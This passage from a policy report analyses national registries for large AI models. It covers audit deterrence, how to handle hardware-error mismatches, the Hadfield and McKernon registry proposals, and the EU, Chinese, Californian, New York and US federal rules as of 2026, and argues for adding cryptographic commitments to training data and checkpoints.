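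The gain from cheating and the penalty for being caught are harder to control. A state that expected a secret model to give it a lasting military advantage might accept almost any penalty. An audit that exposes a secret branch two years later may also come after the state has used the model, when it may be strong enough to ignore the consequences. Deterrence is more convincing for a company that could lose its licence, or for violations that bring only a modest gain. If a state were seeking a decisive advantage, auditors would have to open entries during the training run.

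### When a cheat blames a malfunction

Detection leads to a penalty only if others believe that the developer cheated. If a is the chance that they do, the condition becomes

q · a · L > G

Suppose inspectors catch half of all violations, but the developer persuades them four times out of five that a machine failed. To deter violations, the loss would then have to exceed ten times the gain instead of twice.

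Hardware errors would often be a believable excuse for a mismatch. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect 100 to 1,000 silent hardware errors in a training run. If each error spoiled a different step of a 100,000-step run, an auditor who replayed 300 random steps of an honest run would have a 26% to 95% chance of finding at least one mismatch. An agreement that treated every mismatch as a violation would soon collapse. Cankaya cites the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons as a warning against escalating on ambiguous evidence.

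The two sides could agree to tolerate some mismatches. If 1% of steps contain honest errors and the limit is eight mismatches in 300 checks, an honest developer would wrongly fail only about 0.4% of the time. But ten forbidden steps would raise the expected number of mismatches by just 0.03, and a developer could easily hide them within the limit, so the auditor has to investigate individual mismatches as well as count them.

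Cankaya wants the agreed procedure for handling a mismatch to disclose more at each stage until the two sides can attribute it to error or malice. The draft leaves the details open, but the first steps seem clear. The auditor would repeat the calculation on different hardware. If the new result matched the record, the auditor's first machine was at fault. If the two replays matched each other but not the record, the auditor would examine the batch and replay the neighbouring steps.

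A pattern in the mismatches could then point to the cause. Mismatches from one faulty processor should appear wherever the run used that processor, and the developer's maintenance logs may show when engineers replaced it. Mismatches that occurred only with certain kinds of data would be much harder to blame on hardware. Each claim of malfunction would also open more of the run to inspection, making that excuse riskier for a cheat than for an honest developer. An isolated mismatch might never be explained, and the two sides would need to decide in advance how many of those a developer could have before losing approval for the model.

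## Registries that governments run or have been urged to create

A developer risks losing approval for a model only if a government backs the registry. Several governments already collect information about AI models, but the published rules of the European Union, China, California and New York do not appear to require a cryptographic commitment. Officials mostly receive descriptions, which is also what the first proposals for a national registry called for.

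### Two proposals for a national registry

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly (2023), in *It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, argued that governments knew only what companies chose to tell them. They wanted registration to start slightly above the abilities of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. They suggested that in the United States, a secure office in the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security could run the registry. Developers would give the office a confidential description of each model's size, training methods, training data and known abilities, but would keep the model and data files.

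Deploying or using an unregistered model would be illegal, so customers would ask their suppliers for proof of registration. A developer that deceived the office would face substantial penalties and at least lose its registration. Hadfield and colleagues expected nearly all well-meaning companies to comply, leaving officials free to scrutinize those that did not. That works only if officials can find unregistered models. The office would also have no file to check a suspicious description against. Under this design, developers could supply cryptographic commitments without revealing any more of their secrets.

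McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, worked the idea out in detail, with Hadfield as a co-author. A developer would have to register a model that met any one of these conditions:

- at least 10²⁶ operations of training computation
- at least 10¹⁴ tokens of training data
- at least 10¹² weights active while the model runs
- at least 10²³ operations, if the model was trained mainly on data about a dangerous field, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or makes work in that field easier

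They chose the numbers so that no model released before 2024 would qualify. The table gives the main contents of an entry.

| Subject | What the developer would report | What it could leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Legal name, address and emergency contact | Ownership, revenue and major clients, unless the government asked |
| Size | Total and active weights | Exact figures; the total may be off by 10% |
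| Computation | All training, including fine-tuning | Exact figures; an error of 10% is acceptable |
| Training data | Number of tokens, to within 5%, and types of data from a list | Sources and copyright status |
| Architecture | General type, and the number and kinds of layers | Precise configuration |
| Hardware | Total computing capacity, and the name of any cloud provider | Location of data centres |
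| Security | How it protects weights, data and code | |
| Tests | Methods and results of any tests it ran | Tests it did not choose to run |
| Use | Main purposes, and which parts are open to the public | |
| After release | What it monitors and what would make it respond | |

An official could not check a token count to within 5% from the entry alone. A commitment to the token stream would at least give an auditor something fixed to count. Commitments would also ease McKernon and colleagues' worry about theft. They left out the location of hardware partly for this reason, citing the 2015 hack in which 22.1 million records were stolen from the US government's personnel office.

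Developers would register a model before releasing it publicly. McKernon and colleagues considered asking them to register earlier, as drug regulators do before clinical trials, but thought the information would be unreliable because a developer still training a model has no final test results and may never release it. They accept that a model can do harm before release, such as when someone steals its weights, and would like governments to see more of the development process in the long term.

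Registration at release would be too late for commitments to checkpoints and would miss models that a company uses only internally. The objections to early registration apply to descriptions of a model, not to commitments, which stay accurate when plans change. A government could therefore collect commitments during training and ask for the description at release.

To save work, McKernon and colleagues would let developers register a family of models together. GPT-3 began as a family of eight models and grew to at least 50. A new version would need a full entry only if it exceeded the family's best by about 20% in size, computation, data or a dangerous ability, or if the developer released it more than two years after registering the family. Otherwise the developer would report only its name. Such a rule needs a fixed point of comparison, because if each version were compared with the one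 before, four successive increases of 19% would double the model's size without a full entry. A family entry doesn't identify the file that customers are using, so each version would need its own commitment even if one description covered them all.

McKernon and colleagues propose relying mainly on customers to enforce the rules. A company that built a large model into a phone or a search engine would have to check that the model was registered, just as banks have to verify their clients' identities and American pharmacies have to check that a prescription comes from a licensed practitioner. The government would publish a searchable list, give each model a unique identifier, and issue digital certificates like those that browsers check. Developers and business customers who broke the rules would pay fines in proportion to their turnover.

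This would need fewer inspectors than direct enforcement, and few developers could afford to lose all their large customers. But a certificate would not show a customer that the server is running the registered model.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act includes a public database of AI systems for particular uses, not models in general. According to *Article 49 Registration*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the original text, a provider must register a high-risk system before putting it on the market. Public authorities that use high-risk systems must register too. High-risk areas include recruitment, credit and education. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that safety components of critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply, are registered in national databases, and that only certain authorities can see entries in some security-related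 areas.

The European Commission's *Annex VIII* lists 13 items for a high-risk system, none of which is a cryptographic digest. They include the system's trade name, its purpose, a short description of its data and logic, and a copy of any certificate from an outside assessor.

A provider must also register a product that belongs to a listed area but that the provider has decided is not high-risk. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, reduced this entry from nine items to seven. The deleted items included a short summary of the provider's reasons. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that the provider must still document its assessment, so the reasons now stay in the provider's own files.

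The same law delayed most of the rules for high-risk systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attribute the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities.

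The registration duty itself has formally applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems*, but it has little practical effect so far. The rules that define a high-risk system are among those delayed until December 2027, and Henning (2026) reported in *EU’s high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027* that the database would also be late. The home page of the European Commission's *High-Risk AI Systems Database* already describes it as the official database, but carries the label "POC", the usual abbreviation for proof of concept.

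The rules for general-purpose models are further along. A model trained with at least 10²⁵ operations counts as one with systemic risk. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) said that reaching this threshold would cost tens of millions of euros. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that the model still doesn't pose a systemic risk. The Commission can also designate models on its own initiative, and must publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets.

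Developers usually plan the size of a large run in advance, so this notice can be due before training ends. That timing makes it unusually suitable for a registry of commitments. At present, the developer has to send only the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold.

Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have also had to publish a summary of their training content. For models already on the market by then, they have until August 2027. In the Commission's template, developers name large public datasets and the most heavily used web domains, generally the top 10% by amount of content. They report the amount of text only in broad bands, the highest of which is more than 10 trillion tokens, so developers that trained on 15 trillion and 40 trillion tokens would report the same band.

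National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the omnibus did not change the schedule for these duties. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

### China

China began with a registry of algorithms. McKernon and colleagues trace it to rules from 2021, which regulators extended over the next two years. Companies whose algorithms can influence public opinion or mobilise people must report their name, the field of application and a self-assessment within ten days of launch.

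Chinese rules that took effect in August 2023 added a stricter process for generative AI services offered to the public. In practice, a company cannot launch a covered service until the Cyberspace Administration of China accepts its application, though officials call the process a filing. The agency counted 302 completed filings at the end of 2024 and 346 at the end of March 2025. It publishes each service's name, company and filing number.

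Companies that build products on a filed model go through a simpler local registration and must display the model's name and filing number. This display requirement is similar to the customer check that McKernon and colleagues recommended.

The application includes a safety assessment. A technical document from February 2024 calls for manual inspection of at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, at least 96% of which must be acceptable, and for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. These measures check content, but they apply to whatever data the company presents. A commitment made before anyone drew the sample would fix which collection the company had presented, though only replay could tie that collection to the model.

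### The United States

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, was the closest the federal government came to a registry of training runs. According to McKernon and colleagues, developers had to notify the government of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For the most capable models, they also had to report current and planned training, the ownership and protection of the weights, and safety test results. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring developers to report every quarter and include their plans for the next six months. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department finalized the proposal.

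States then passed their own laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report on each new model when they release it. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Developers have 15 days to report a serious safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens lives. They can redact trade secrets from published documents but must keep the full text for five years.

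New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it to follow California's law more closely. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to report incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers. Neither state asks for a digest of the model that a report describes.

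In June 2026, Trump ordered a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes two government interventions that month. The Commerce Department invoked export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 after a government request.

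According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), the details of the framework were still secret in early November, so outsiders can't tell whether officials record exactly which version they test. A company could change a system a great deal in 30 days, and a commitment to the tested weights and scaffold would show whether it had released the same one.

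The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is also voluntary. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI of every kind. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have until 31 December to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Those standards could require companies to keep cryptographic commitments to their checkpoints and training data, which would give the new auditors a fixed record to work from.

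### The rules compared

| Rule | Who reports | What triggers it | When | What they file | What is public | Digest or commitment required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU database | Providers, and public bodies that use the systems | A high-risk use, such as recruitment | Before sale or use; delayed in practice | Description, status and certificates | Most entries | No |
| EU notice of systemic risk | Developers | 10²⁵ operations, or designation | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that they will | Evidence that the model meets it | A list of models | No |
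| EU training summary | Developers of general-purpose models | Release in the EU | At release | Types and main sources of data | The whole summary | No |
| China's generative AI filing | Companies that serve the public | Possible influence on public opinion | Before launch | Safety assessment and tests | Service, company and filing number | None in the published rules |
| California's SB 53 | Developers, with more duties for large ones | 10²⁶ operations; $500 million in revenue for the extra duties | At release, at regular intervals and after incidents | Risk plans, model reports and incident reports | Plans and model reports, with redactions | No |
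| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers | Similar to California's | From January 2027; incidents within 72 hours | Risk plans and incident reports | Plans, with redactions | No |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Developers | 10²⁶ operations | Before and during training | Plans, security measures and test results | Nothing routinely | No |
| June 2026 framework | Companies that volunteer | An advanced model | Up to 30 days before release | Access to the model | Details withheld | Unknown |
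| White House Accord | Six companies | Signing the accord | Auditors by 31 December 2026 | No filing on individual models reported | The deadlines | None reported |

Governments have lists of services, companies and models, but none that would let them identify a particular file, so they could not tell from a filing if a developer later replaced the weights. Timing is almost as big a gap, because most reports come at release or later, when a developer has had months to revise its records. Of the rules that concern individual models, only the EU notice and the revoked American order cover a training run before it finishes.

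China examines data and models' answers most closely before launch, while the EU publishes the most about training data. A government that wanted a registry of cryptographic commitments could build on either system, since companies already have to file information under both.

### Adding a commitment to the EU's training summary

The EU's training summary is the simplest place to start. The AI Act has the Commission's AI Office write the template, so the Commission could add an optional line for a cryptographic commitment without new legislation. A compulsory line might face a legal challenge, because the Act requires a summary of the training content and a company could argue that a commitment is not a summary.

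The developer would include two salted Merkle roots in the summary, one for its filtered documents and one for the ordered token stream. Each root is 64 characters long. Because the summary is public, anyone could save a copy and notice if the developer later changed it.

Suppose a newspaper sues the developer in 2029 for training on its articles, and the developer gives the court a dataset that contains none. Under today's rules, the newspaper would have trouble showing that someone had removed them. The published list of domains would not settle the question, because it omits sites outside the top 10%. With a registered root, a court-appointed expert could compute the dataset's root and compare it with the one in the summary. If they differed, the developer would have to explain why it had produced a different file. If they matched, the expert could search the dataset for the articles and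 recalculate the ranking of domains to check the original summary.

The developer could still have cleaned its dataset before publishing the summary, since the summary isn't due until release. For models above 10²⁵ operations, the Commission could close much of this gap by asking developers to submit a first root with their notice of systemic risk. Linking the registered data to the model would still require replay.

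A provider could also put a commitment to the certified version of its system in the EU's database for high-risk systems, where the entry has room for an "additional unambiguous reference" that identifies the system. If a rejected job applicant complained about a recruitment tool two years later, the authority could test the version that the assessor had approved and find out whether the provider had sold a different one. In California, a developer could publish a commitment to the unredacted text of each safety report. The attorney general could use it to confirm that a document handed over in the fourth year was the one the developer had written in the first.

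### Compute thresholds age

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) criticise rules that apply once a model has used a set amount of training computation. They argue that such rules catch a growing number of ordinary models as computing gets cheaper, and can also miss powerful ones. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that reasoned at length before answering and beat many larger models at mathematics and programming. Ball and Ramakrishnan think its training computation was almost certainly below the 10²⁶ threshold in SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed that month.

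McKernon and colleagues acknowledged part of the problem, citing estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight or nine months. If that rate continued from September 2024 to December 2026, a developer could now achieve with about 10²⁵ operations what then took 10²⁶. Pre-training and mid-training *K2-Horizon*'s largest model took about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a quarter of the EU's threshold and a fortieth of California's. The model is also well below the limits that McKernon and colleagues proposed for tokens and active weights.

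Governments can revise a threshold. The European Commission may update the EU's threshold and can designate models that fall below it, and a California agency must recommend changes to the state's definitions every year from 2027. But a revision doesn't help with models that fell below the old threshold when they were trained, because nobody had to record them. A registry could keep a record of such models by requiring cryptographic commitments at a much lower threshold than descriptions.

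What counts towards the total is also hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include the computation that generated synthetic data, or count a stretch of training twice if it failed and had to restart. They also describe a harder case, in which a company uses a registered model to discover a better architecture, then trains a second model with that architecture using much less computation. They ask whether the second model should inherit the first one's obligations.

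A registry could make these questions less urgent, though it would not answer them. If developers recorded synthetic data, restarts and starting models as separate items, a regulator that changed the definition in 2028 could recount older runs from the existing entries. The borrowed architecture would remain a difficult case, because no file connects two models that share only an idea.

### Regulating companies instead of models

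Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the law's coverage on characteristics of the company. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much this year. They compare this with American financial regulation, where products change quickly and many of a bank's obligations depend on its size.

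One argument for regulating AI companies rather than individual models is that some risks don't belong to any one model. A developer could fail to protect a valuable training method or to notice a saboteur on its staff, and a rule about model files would miss both. It could also own two models that are dangerous only in combination. And if the law covers the company, officials don't have to decide when an altered model becomes a new one. They can ask the company to report regularly on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it has found in the models it is training or running.

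Companies might try to split their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat connected companies as one, and that so few developers work at this level that any attempt would be obvious. They admit that their approach might not be enough if dangerous models from smaller developers spread widely, and that they have no very good answer to this problem.

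A registry could use both a spending rule and a compute threshold. The spending rule could determine which companies must take part, and each of them could then make cryptographic commitments for every training job above a modest size. The regulator would not need to define what counts as a new model, because every saved checkpoint would have its own commitment. The compute threshold would cover some of the smaller developers that the spending rule missed.

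Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss hybrids of model-based and company-based regulation and call one version a sensible intermediate step. Less than three months later, California adopted something similar in SB 53. A single large model brings a developer under the law, the developer's revenue determines how much it must do, and many of the duties concern its own procedures.

### Paperwork for small developers

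McKernon and colleagues warn that detailed reporting could slow research and that smaller firms may one day cross the thresholds they propose. This objection is weak today for the largest models, because a company that can spend tens of millions of euros on one training run can afford the reporting. It is stronger for the EU's database, where a small firm that sells recruitment software may have to register even if it has never trained a large model.

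Commitments would add little paperwork, but storing the files they commit to could be expensive for a small developer. The rules should therefore make the duty to keep files lighter for smaller training runs.

A ban on unregistered models would also create work for customers, many of them small. McKernon and colleagues would limit the ban to models above the registration thresholds and delay it until 6 to 12 months after the registry opens, to give people time to learn about it. Most customers would not have to do anything if models came with a certificate that software could check automatically.

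### Whether registration would turn into licensing

Hadfield and colleagues present registration as a foundation for licensing in areas where policymakers decide they need it, such as models that manage a power grid. McKernon and colleagues say that a registry should not include a licence and is not a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation. But they list licensing systems, restricted access to powerful models and compulsory off switches among the policies it could support, so a company that fears licensing has some reason to be suspicious.

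The main danger is the ban on using unregistered models, because an official can keep a model off the market by delaying its registration. China's filing system already works much like this.

The risk would remain without the registry, though. The United States had no registry in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export-control powers granted by Congress to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. A registration law could give developers more protection by requiring the office to issue an identifier within a day of receiving a complete entry and allowing only a court to cancel it. An office that received only commitments would also have less excuse for delay, because it could check that an entry was complete but could not read the contents and object to them.
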